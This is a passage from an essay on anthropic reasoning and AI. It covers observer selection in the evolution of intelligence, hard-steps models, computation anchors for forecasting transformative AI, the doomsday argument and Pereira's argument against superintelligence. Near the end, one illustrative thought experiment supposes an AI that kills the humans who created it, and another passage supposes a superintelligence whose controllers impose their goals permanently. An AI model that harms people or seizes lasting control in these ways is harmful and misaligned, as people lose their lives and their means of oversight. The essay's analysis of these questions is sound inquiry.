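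Brain anatomy supports the view that birds developed their abilities separately. According to reporting quoted on the economist Brad DeLong's blog, the mature circuits for complex cognition look remarkably alike in birds and mammals, but develop at different times, in different orders and in different brain regions. The research group AI Impacts compared birds with primates because their cortical tissue is organised differently. Participants in the study did not judge either group's behaviour to be more intelligent. This suggests that more than one kind of brain can reach roughly this level of intelligence.

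How much should the animals change our minds? Shulman and Bostrom point out that our confidence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our confidence in all the particular ways it could be hard. Ruling out some of these reduces the total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that you start with these probabilities, and that the animals completely rule out the third possibility:

| Where evolution needed extraordinary luck | Before | After |
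|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 20% | 29% |
| up to the first nervous systems | 30% | 43% |
| between those and animals like crows | 30% | 0% |
| between animals like crows and humans | 20% | 29% |

The probability that intelligence evolves easily from start to finish rises only from 20 to 29 per cent. But engineers don't have to create life or grow cells, so they may care only whether there is a great obstacle *after* the first nervous systems. The probability that there isn't one rises from 50 to 71 per cent. The evidence from animals is therefore more useful for judging AI than for judging how common intelligence is in the universe.

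### Luck that the animals don't rule out

The table is based on the assumption that the third possibility is completely ruled out, which is too generous. A crow's brain may work in a way that produces clever behaviour but could never develop into anything like a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people although their methods don't carry over easily to other tasks. If crows and octopuses are like that, we can learn little about human-level intelligence from how easily they evolved.

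The luck could also be in something that all these animals share with us. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once on Earth. Neurons might have useful properties that current models miss. The ancestor may also have had a less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. An obscure gene could have helped intelligence evolve repeatedly in the same way. Crows and elephants may also share later luck with us, if the extinction of the dinosaurs made room for more intelligent birds and mammals.

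Finally, the fact that no animal outside our own line has reached the human level is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stretch is hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including all the other hominids, and are now the dominant tool-users. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if the last stretch is easy.

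Shulman's slides reduce this to three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between crow-level and human-level intelligence. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. We would find such a design in our past because planets without one rarely produce observers, and engineers might have to find an equally good design themselves. Under SSA, the choice among the three still depends a good deal on one's prior, because none of the likelihood ratios is extreme.

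### How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on how much computing power engineers would need. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate in 2012, assuming that the important part of evolution began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. They counted neurons rather than animals because a genetic algorithm would plausibly have to simulate each variant's brain as it develops and learns in order to test it.

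There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten allows for all other animals. An extremely simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Models that treat groups of neurons together could need 100 to 1,000 times less computation, while the most detailed models need around 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required FLOPS by a billion.

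Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. Multiplying their inputs gives the same upper figure but a lower figure of about 10³⁴, and they don't explain the difference. Their conclusion holds with either lower figure. The most powerful supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so another century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and barely reach even 10³¹.

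Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection's power goes into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But evolution already had a physical world to work in, and simulating one would take more computation if it had to be realistic. They doubted that this version of the argument could succeed, which leaves the argument from problem difficulty.

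### Correcting later forecasts for luck

Similar estimates went into one of the best-known AI forecasts of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the research group Epoch AI, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered six estimates of that amount. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

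Her calculation, as set out by Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, multiplies three rough numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra's estimate is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a rate. Running a computer at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS for a year would take about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, so Cotra's estimate is towards the lower end of that range. She gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast and treated it as a soft upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt also tried a different method, based on how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun and how efficiently bodies and brains turn energy into computation. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, close to Cotra's figure.

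The agreement is reassuring only about how much computation took place on Earth. If evolution usually fails to produce human-level intelligence, an engineer who repeats it once should expect to fail too. Suppose that only one planet in a million with nervous systems goes on to produce human-level intelligence. One success would then take about a million runs on average, raising the requirement from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations. In general, the expected requirement is the number of operations per run divided by the chance of success, and we can't infer that chance from Earth's success alone. Ahuja and Schmidt list this anthropic criticism, credit it to Ege Erdil, and put its effect at up to six orders of magnitude.

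Under SIA the correction should be modest, because SIA makes it very improbable that evolution's chance of success was tiny. Under SSA the correction could be far larger than a factor of a million, unless other evidence limits how much luck evolution needed after the first neurons. Luck before that point doesn't matter here, because engineers wouldn't be repeating those earlier steps.

One long run may also take much less computation than many separate ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence requires n hard steps, each with an expected wait longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all in time t is proportional to tⁿ. A simulation doesn't have to stop when a star gets too hot. If the chance of success in the time available on Earth were 1 in 10²⁰, restarting after each failure would take about 10²⁰ runs. A single run would have a reasonable chance of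 success if it lasted roughly 10^(20/n) times as long, which is ten billion times with two hard steps, 10,000 times with five and 100 times with ten. This wouldn't work if an inferior kind of nervous system could take over early and block better ones, because a longer run would stay stuck.

### Direct evidence from AI systems

Estimates like these mattered most when there was little other evidence. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt considered Cotra's report less informative than it had been two years earlier, because people could extrapolate from the progress of actual AI. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) still calls the report a landmark and credits it with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that AI becomes more capable as developers train larger models with more computation. That success doesn't test the evolution anchor, because an upper limit of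 10⁴¹ operations is compatible with transformative AI requiring any smaller number.

By late 2026, AI systems were measurably speeding up AI research, and engineers had built them by training neural networks on data, not by repeating natural selection. This evidence largely avoids the selection effect, because our existence guaranteed only that evolution had succeeded on our planet, not that neural networks would work. Progress in AI therefore counts in full even under SSA, as echolocation does. Once a machine has an ability, it no longer matters to engineers how lucky evolution was to produce it.

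The evolutionary argument is still relevant to abilities that machines have not yet shown, since the evidence from animals gives some reason to expect no enormous obstacle to them. We can learn much less from progress in AI about how often intelligence evolves, because engineers took a different route from evolution and trained their systems largely on human writing. Estimates of how often it evolves still depend on biology and on whether one uses SSA or SIA.

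## Reading the timing of evolution for hidden obstacles

All observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but not necessarily that it took most of the planet's habitable life, as it did on Earth. This timing is therefore evidence even under SSA. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used it to argue that intelligence needed extraordinary luck to evolve. His model also limits which parts of our evolutionary history could have required that luck, and this limit matters more to someone building AI.

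### Carter's coincidence

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years, so intelligence arrived roughly halfway through. He found this odd because the processes that set the pace of evolution seem unrelated to those that set the lifetime of a star. The time needed to evolve intelligence might have been millions of times longer or shorter than the star's lifetime.

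Shulman and Bostrom restate Carter's argument in terms of probability. We know too little biology to calculate how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable forever, so we should spread our initial probability over a huge range of times. Only a small part of that range is close to the Earth's habitable period, so the average wait is probably either much shorter or much longer than that period. If it were much shorter, nearly all civilisations would have evolved when their planets were young, and we would be a rare exception. If it is much longer, most planets never produce a civilisation, but the few that do must do so before they become uninhabitable, so our evolving after 4.4 billion years is unremarkable. Carter concluded that the average wait is much longer and that intelligent life is very rare.

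Suppose that intelligence depends on a single chance event and that planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years, which is closer to recent estimates. If the average wait is half a billion years, only about 1 in 7,500 of the planets that develop intelligence takes 4.4 billion years or longer to do so. If the average wait is a trillion years, 1 in 5 does. Our late arrival therefore favours the longer wait by about 1,500 to 1.

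That calculation uses SSA because it compares shares of the planets that succeed. Under SIA, the number that succeed also matters, and with a trillion-year wait only about 1 planet in 180 does. This reduces the advantage of the longer wait from a factor of 1,500 to about 8, and the advantage disappears once the average wait exceeds about eight trillion years.

Daniel Whitmire disputes Carter's related argument that life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire thinks Carter gives the evidence a probability of 1 merely because we already have it, which shouldn't matter when we test a theory. But under SSA the probability is 1 because the sample contains only planets with observers. Whitmire's conclusion is easier to defend if we reject that way of sampling.

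### Why hard steps all look alike

Carter explained the long wait by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) compares these steps to locks. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations they have tried. The locks have from one to five dials, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. With unlimited time, you could probably tell which lock was which from how long each took to open.

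Now suppose each person has only an hour for all five locks, and you hear only about those who succeed. In Hanson's example, one successful person opened the locks in 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You can still pick out the two easy locks, but the other three look the same, even though one is a hundred times as hard as another. Over many successful attempts, the three hard locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, with 0.24 hours left at the end. A lock that would take a million years on average to open without the time limit would fit this pattern too.

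The reason is that a lock with an average wait of μ has a chance of about dt/μ of opening in any short interval dt. If n hard locks have to open in order, the chance that they open at a particular series of times is about

(dt)ⁿ / (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ)

The times themselves don't appear in this formula, so every possible schedule is equally likely. Making a lock harder reduces the number of people who succeed, but it doesn't change how their hour is divided up. Adding together all the schedules that finish by time t gives

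P(all n open by time t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ)

The chance of completing n hard steps within time t grows as tⁿ, as long as t is much shorter than the average wait for each step.

Among the successes, the opening times are like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T, the total time allowed. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so each hard step and the time left over at the end all average T/(n + 1). Individual histories can be much less regular, since with five hard steps the standard deviation of a piece is about 85 per cent of its average length.

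The mathematician David Aldous has shown that similar results hold when the chance of success changes over time, or when evolution can take many branching paths. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports this work and Aldous's warning not to rely too much on simple models.

### How many hard steps Earth's history allows

The time left over is useful because we can estimate it without knowing which steps were hard. If the Earth has 1.1 of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, we completed the steps when 80 per cent of the time had gone. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is 0.8ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the probability of our actual date relative to its probability with only one hard step.

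| Hard steps | Average time left, in billions of years | Share finishing as early as Earth | Relative probability of our date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.00000003 |

Shulman and Bostrom quote the 21 per cent figure for seven steps, and Shulman concludes in his slides that there were probably between zero and seven. The table supports a rough limit of this kind, but not a sharp cutoff at seven. Four or five steps fit best, but only about twice as well as one. Dozens fit badly and hundreds are practically impossible, so selection can't have hidden a long series of lucky improvements to the brain.

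The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long the Earth would have stayed habitable. Carter at first proposed one or two, because he thought about half of the habitable period was still left. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after climate models had lowered estimates of that period. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models that give the Earth between 1.0 and 1.9 billion more habitable years. If 1.9 billion years remain, the best fit is three steps.

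Timing also can't reveal unlikely steps that involve no waiting. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, another post on Hanson's blog, distinguishes steps that evolution can keep attempting from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail at the first attempt. Shulman and Bostrom's example is an early nervous system that prevents better ones from evolving. If nervous systems evolve quickly but only one kind in a billion can develop into a human brain, very few planets will produce intelligence, but evolution on those planets will look no slower than if every kind could. The limit of about seven therefore applies only to steps that involve waiting.

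Disasters could also mean that the real number of hard steps is higher than the simple model suggests. If an asteroid can wipe out the organisms that have made a hard step, the planets that succeed will tend to be those where the remaining steps followed quickly. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include such setbacks. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of disaster, because a longer quiet period also gives evolution more chances to succeed.

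### Luck since the apes and since the first mammals

The most important result for AI is Shulman and Bostrom's inference that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The last hard step could be this recent because intelligent observers should appear soon after it, whenever it happens. The earlier steps could have happened at any time in the past 4.4 billion years, so if there were seven hard steps in all, the chance that any of the other six fell within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 per cent.

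In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) goes further and rules out even one hard step, arguing that the time between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* is too short for one to be plausible. This depends on when the step first became possible. If only an ape could have taken it, it had been possible for a few million years at most, and a hard step would rarely happen so soon. But if the descendants of crows or elephants could have taken it too, it may have been possible for a hundred million years, and our ancestors were just the first to take it. Timing alone therefore supports the claim that there was at most one hard step better than the claim that there were none.

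Yudkowsky says nearly the same about evolution from mouse-like ancestors to humans. He estimates that it took fifty million years, which makes a hard step in that period "improbable, though not quite impossible". If there were seven hard steps in total, the chance of waiting no longer than that for the last one is about 7 per cent. But Shulman dates mammals to 280 million years ago in his slides. If early mammals were already about as intelligent as mice, the wait could have been that long, and the chance rises to about a third. The case that evolution from mice to humans was easy is then much weaker than the same case for evolution from apes, unless one adds the evidence from crows, elephants and other animals that evolved intelligence separately.

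### Yudkowsky's barrier below the mouse

Yudkowsky concludes that evolving from mouse to human intelligence was probably about as hard as it looks. If observer selection is hiding an enormous obstacle, it is more likely to be earlier, for example between spiders and lizards. An intelligence explosion could run into that obstacle only before its machines reached the general intelligence of a mouse.

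He doesn't expect such an obstacle to stop engineers permanently. Evolution rarely produces a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are of little use, but people can design one in their heads. Even if mice evolved on only one in 10⁵⁰ of the planets where they could have, engineers might find the missing idea without much trouble, and if they didn't, they could study living mice.

The obstacle might still cause a delay. Yudkowsky imagines researchers building fairly stupid programs that are good at programming and can improve themselves many times over. Despite their different designs, the programs all get stuck at about the same point, below the level of a mouse. On the hard-step model, they might lack one thing that evolution found only by great luck, and progress after that might be easier, even if self-improvement seemed to have run out. He would then advise worrying about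 the first AI to get past the sticking point, because it might improve a great deal very quickly. Shulman similarly concludes that mouse-level or chimp-level AI might give little warning before human-level AI.

Yudkowsky doubts that the advice deserves much confidence, because it depends on a complicated argument that he can't simplify. He thinks its distinctive prediction is that many different systems would stall at the same place, which he wouldn't otherwise expect. In general, he thinks reasoning about observers gives little detailed guidance on an intelligence explosion.

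By late 2026 there was no sign of such a stall, and METR assessed that progress on Anthropic's models was speeding up. This doesn't refute the hard-step model, since Yudkowsky never claimed that whatever was hard for evolution must stop engineers. But his advice was about what to do if progress stalled, so it hasn't yet applied.

Current systems are also difficult to place on Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans. The scale works best if machines gain abilities in roughly the order that animals did, and language models didn't. They can write software, which no chimpanzee can do, but they learned largely from human writing and have never had to find food or escape predators. Yudkowsky allows for this in a footnote, where he imagines an AI that is far ahead of lizards in some respects but lacks one vital thing that mice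 have.

If that describes current systems, the obstacle could still be ahead of them. It would appear as the same missing ability in many systems rather than as low ability overall. But a shared weakness wouldn't be enough to identify the obstacle, because developers train many models in similar ways on similar text. The weakness could come from that training and be unrelated to any hard step in evolution.

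### Waiting for oxygen

Carter's argument depends on our late arrival having no other good explanation. He rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. In a reassessment published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues reply that earth scientists can think of several reasons, the best known being a lack of oxygen.

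The Earth's air contained at most a trace of oxygen for up to the first 52 per cent of the planet's history. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, when about 91 per cent of that history had passed. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. On this account, humans evolved late because they needed breathable air, not because evolution needed billions of years of luck to produce them.

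Mills and colleagues also question whether the usual candidates for hard steps were improbable. The most popular are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.9 billion that the model predicts for five steps in 5.5 billion years, which the paper counts in the model's favour. This support is modest, because the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest, and five random points are usually less evenly spaced.

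Each of these steps seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking they were improbable, but other instances may have disappeared without trace. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium, and biologists have widely treated this as a unique event. Yet an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same 90 to 140 million years ago, and we know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If such a small group had lived and died out in the distant past, we would almost certainly not have recognised it from fossils. The first occurrence of a step can also prevent later ones. Early organisms may have outcompeted any new forms of life, and the oxygen from photosynthesis later destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

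Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* quotes Mills as saying that "hard steps may not actually exist". In the paper, Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have refuted it. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it took great luck, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. They argue that oxygen was probably bound to accumulate once photosynthesis existed, but they don't know whether the Earth was fast, slow or typical.

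*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that this criticism reduced the impact of a later model of expanding alien civilisations by Hanson and others, which relies on hard steps. A defender of hard steps can reply that the two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have had to wait for both oxygen and luck. Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out that built-in delays like the wait for oxygen tighten the limit on the number of hard steps.

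Suppose that the last stages of our evolution couldn't begin until 400 million years ago, and that the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left. Evolution then had 1.5 billion years for these stages and finished them in the first 400 million. If they included one hard step, 27 per cent of the planets that completed them in time would finish this early. With two hard steps the share falls to 7 per cent, and with three to 2 per cent. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, there is less room for hidden luck between the early land animals and us, which makes the evolutionary argument for AI somewhat stronger.

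Astronomers may be able to test the rival explanations by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Oxygen-rich air should be rare even on planets with life if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there are no hard steps. Observer selection doesn't distort this evidence, because our existence didn't depend on those planets. But oxygen in their air would reveal little about how easily brains evolve, which is the part of the question that matters most for AI.

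## Judging from our early place in history whether an explosion is coming

The timing of evolution can reveal luck in our past, but little about what comes after us. Some people instead reason about the future from the possibility that we are living very early. If an intelligence explosion fills the galaxy with minds, everyone alive today is among the first tiny fraction of all observers. Under SSA, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves that early, so our early place is evidence against such a future.

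### The doomsday argument and how SIA cancels it

Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but didn't publish it, and Leslie first published it in 1989. Ćirković explains it with two urns that look the same. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to a million. You draw a ball at random from one urn and get number 7. The chance of this is 1 in 10 with the small urn and 1 in a million with the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 that you drew from the small urn. In the doomsday argument, your birth rank, your place in the order of all births, corresponds to the number on the ball.

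Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, cites an estimate that 109 billion people have been born so far, or roughly 10¹¹. Suppose that two futures are equally likely before you consider your rank. In the small future, there will be 2 × 10¹¹ observers in total. In the large one, an explosion raises the total to 10²⁰. Under SSA, you are equally likely to have any rank, so each rank has probability 1/N in a world of N observers. The likelihood ratio in favour of the small future is

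(1 / (2 × 10¹¹)) / (1 / 10²⁰) = 5 × 10⁸

The odds are now 500 million to 1 in favor of the small future, so the probability of the large one has fallen from 1/2 to about 2 in a billion.

Under SIA, you also multiply the probability of each future by its number of observers, which favours the large future by exactly the same factor. The odds of small against large become

(1/2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 1/(2 × 10¹¹)) / (1/2 × 10²⁰ × 1/10²⁰) = 1

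Any other totals would give the same result, because each future contains exactly one person with your birth rank. Ćirković rejects SIA, but he accepts that the cancellation is exact and credits a 1994 paper by Kopf, Krtouš and Page with demonstrating it.

Readers discussing the online post *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* raised an example, numbered shop tickets, that can show how SSA and SIA differ. Suppose one shop gives out 100 tickets before it closes and another gives out a million. If someone picks a shop by tossing a coin, draws one of its tickets at random and gets number 20, the ticket almost certainly came from the shop with 100. But if you find a number 20 in the street, it is equally likely to have come from either shop, since each gave out one. SSA treats your birth rank like the drawn ticket, and SIA treats it like the ticket found in the street.

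The doomsday argument also works with more than two possible futures. Lacki starts with a prior proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of people who will ever live, so the total is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range. Multiplying by the SSA likelihood of 1/N gives 1/N², and the probability that the total will reach at least N is then about 10¹¹/N. That is 5 per cent for twenty times as many people as have lived so far, and one in a billion for 10²⁰. Under SIA, the extra weight of N again cancels the 1/N likelihood, which leaves the prior unchanged.

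Lacki rejects both rules. He objects that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100, then returns to even odds on learning the year. A defender of SIA can answer that the steps only organise the calculation, and that nobody has to hold the intermediate opinion because everyone who does the calculation already knows roughly when they live.

### Which explosions the argument counts against

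Even under SSA, the argument counts only against there being a large number of observers in your reference class, not against an explosion as such. The table compares five futures, each given a starting probability of 20 per cent only for illustration.

| Future | Total observers | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explosion, and humanity dies out after as many births again | 2 × 10¹¹ | 25% | 20% |
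| No explosion, and people settle the galaxy | 10²⁰ | almost 0 | 20% |
| An explosion soon kills everyone, and the machines are not observers | 10¹¹ | 50% | 20% |
| An explosion produces only a few machine minds, and as many people again are born | 2 × 10¹¹ | 25% | 20% |
| An explosion fills the galaxy with machine observers | 10²⁰ | almost 0 | 20% |

In this example, SSA raises the total probability of an explosion from 60 to 75 per cent, because the worst explosion leaves the fewest observers. With other priors, the total could have fallen. SSA lowers the probabilities of the two galactic futures by the same factor, although one involves no superintelligent machines.

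The argument also doesn't require us to be near the beginning of history. Lacki points out that the penalty comes from the factor 1/N, which applies to any fact that singles out one of N equally likely observers. If you didn't know your birth rank but knew you were a biological human, you could make much the same argument against a future in which nearly all observers are machines.

### Counting machines, animals and people who ask

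So a lot depends on whether machine minds belong in the reference class. Suppose the small future has 2 × 10¹¹ people, and two possible explosions have the same number of people plus some machine minds. One adds 10²⁰ machine minds, each with a thousandth as much experience as a person. The other adds only 1,000, each with as much experience as 10¹⁵ people. The table gives the approximate odds under SSA for the small future against each explosion, starting from odds of 1 to 1.

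| What you count | Against 10²⁰ small machine minds | Against 1,000 giant machine minds |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Every mind once | 500 million to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Every mind in proportion to its experience | 500,000 to 1 | 5 million to 1 |

Under SIA, all six entries are 1 to 1, because the choice of class and weights cancels out.

Someone who uses SSA can defend the first row by saying that a machine which knows it is a machine isn't in our situation. Bostrom allows narrower reference classes for similar reasons. But the doomsday argument still counts against a future with vast numbers of *humans*, and we can't use it to distinguish an explosion that replaces us from an ordinary extinction.

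*The Meta-Anthropic Argument* suggests an even narrower class. People are most likely to wonder about their place in history soon after science develops, when they know enough to ask the question but have no better way to answer it. If the class contains only people who are puzzled in this way, our early date is unsurprising even if humanity goes on to settle the stars. SSA then limits only how many people will ever be puzzled, not how many will live.

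The post also objects to the sampling itself. It argues that nobody can draw at random from everyone who will ever live until humanity is extinct, so "I am probably typical of all humans, past and future" is an invalid prior. Leslie's emerald example partly answers this, because it seems right to count people who haven't been born yet when we know that they will be. It doesn't settle whether to count them when the question is whether they will exist.

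Widening the class to include animals can make SSA favour the small future only very slightly. Suppose there have been 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time over the past 400 million years, and that each lives for a year. That makes 4 × 10²⁷ insects. If each one counts as much as a person, an explosion that adds 10²⁰ minds increases the total by only 1 part in 40 million. For the same reason, a large class brought SSA close to SIA in the case of the sailor's child. The doomsday argument against an explosion therefore works only if there is some reason to leave most animals out or to give them very little weight.

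### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second option. He proposes a "super-strong" self-sampling assumption. Like Bostrom's strong version, it samples observer-moments, but it makes larger minds, those with more conscious experience at a given moment, more likely to be sampled. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where a random point is more likely to be in water than on land, although there are more countries than oceans.

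Pereira needs to weight minds by size because he uses the widest possible reference class, all conscious observers at all times. If each animal counted once, humans would be a tiny and unusually intelligent minority even among mammals, so we couldn't expect to be typical observers whatever happens in the future. Weighting by size might make human experience a reasonable share of the total.

His argument is about machines that exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. If we create one, he expects that we or the machines will create many more, and that together they will have most of the conscious experience that ever exists. Human experience would then be far from typical, which is improbable under his rule. He concludes that we will probably not create such machines. The argument would be the same for a single enormous machine, as the table's column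 for giant minds shows.

Pereira thinks this also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long should make you less confident that it is at least ten miles long. He gives no figure for either probability, and he doesn't claim to know what would stop us from building superintelligence. We might destroy ourselves first, or it might be much harder to build than people expect.

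Pereira considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. Future computers might use their power to simulate human-level minds, but he doubts that these simulations could be both detailed and numerous enough. Or the machines might not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by following rules, like a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up what to write, without understanding any of it. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious.

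A more basic objection is that Pereira chose the rule to make humans typical. He writes that it is "required for human observer-samples to be typical". If we can adjust the rule until we look typical, then looking typical under it is no evidence that the rule is right. *Antropocentric Bias* argues more broadly that all anthropic reasoning is ad hoc unless observers are metaphysically special, because otherwise there is no reason to sample from them rather than from other physical patterns.

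Pereira has some independent reasons for the weighting. Without it, an animal would go from counting for nothing to counting as much as a human as soon as it had the faintest consciousness. Bostrom, who was inclined to give faster minds more observer-moments, had also wondered in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more. These are good reasons to weight minds in some way, but they don't determine which weighting to use.

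The argument depends heavily on the choice of measure, and the most obvious one, the number of neurons, doesn't make us typical. Eight billion people with about 10¹¹ neurons each have roughly 10²¹ neurons, while the world's insects have about 10²⁴. A random neuron alive today is therefore about a thousand times as likely to belong to an insect as to a person, and including the past makes the imbalance much larger. For humans to be typical, a mind's weight has to grow much faster than its number of neurons. Pereira suggests that integrated information theory, which assigns every system a quantity of consciousness called Φ, might one day provide a suitable measure, but he accepts that whether humans would make up enough of the total is an open question. Until someone has a measure with independent support, we can't use the argument to tell how strongly our existence counts against superintelligence,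 even if we accept SSA.

### Whether AI would be conscious

The LessWrong post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* starts from the same observation but draws a different conclusion. If conscious AIs will fill the future, a random observer should expect to be one of them. We aren't, so perhaps advanced AI will fill the future without being conscious. The author calls this a musing and is more inclined to think that such reasoning is a poor way for a civilisation to predict its future.

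The two arguments are largely compatible. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that machines will fill the galaxy, and an 80 per cent chance that they would be conscious if they did. The probability of both is 40 per cent, which SSA reduces almost to zero. That leaves 50 percentage points for no expansion and 10 for an expansion of unconscious machines. After rescaling, the chance that machines fill the galaxy has fallen to 17 per cent, in line with Pereira's conclusion. But if they do fill it, they are almost certainly not conscious, as the LessWrong post suggests. The lost probability is divided between the remaining possibilities in proportion to their priors, so strong evidence that an explosion is coming would move someone who uses SSA towards the view that machines lack consciousness.

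This is an odd way to learn about machine minds, since it involves no examination of machines. One reader of the post illustrates the problem with two universes, in each of which 10¹¹ humans create an AI that kills them. The AI in one universe is conscious and multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious beings, while the AI in the other isn't conscious. If the humans in both universes use SSA and include the machines in their reference class, they all become almost certain that their AI won't be conscious, and half of them are wrong. If they use SIA, they consider both possibilities equally likely.

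Another reader replies that only 1 observer in 10³⁹ is wrong if you count the machines as well. That is true, but it is a weak defence of SSA, because the conscious machines can tell which universe they are in under either rule. A better defence, as in God's Coin Toss, is that only one of the universes is real.

### Whether we live at the most influential time

SSA also appears in an argument that doesn't predict a small future. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, asks whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will eventually have an astronomical number of members. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. If later people will have more influence, someone who cares about the distant future may do better to save money for them.

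The claim would be true on one common view of an intelligence explosion. The first superintelligent machine, or the people who control it, might gain enough power to impose their goals permanently. Whoever could affect the machine's design would then have more influence than anyone who lived later.

MacAskill applies SSA to influence instead of birth rank. If n people will ever live, your initial probability of being among the m most influential should be m/n. With a trillion trillion people, the chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion. Even with a hundred trillion, it is one in 100 million. He accepts SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument but not this one, because SIA makes a large future more likely and this argument is about our place within a large future.

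MacAskill acknowledges that a low prior isn't always decisive. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we believe it when we see it dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious of reasoning that puts us at the centre of history, because people easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. He estimates that a controlled trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3.

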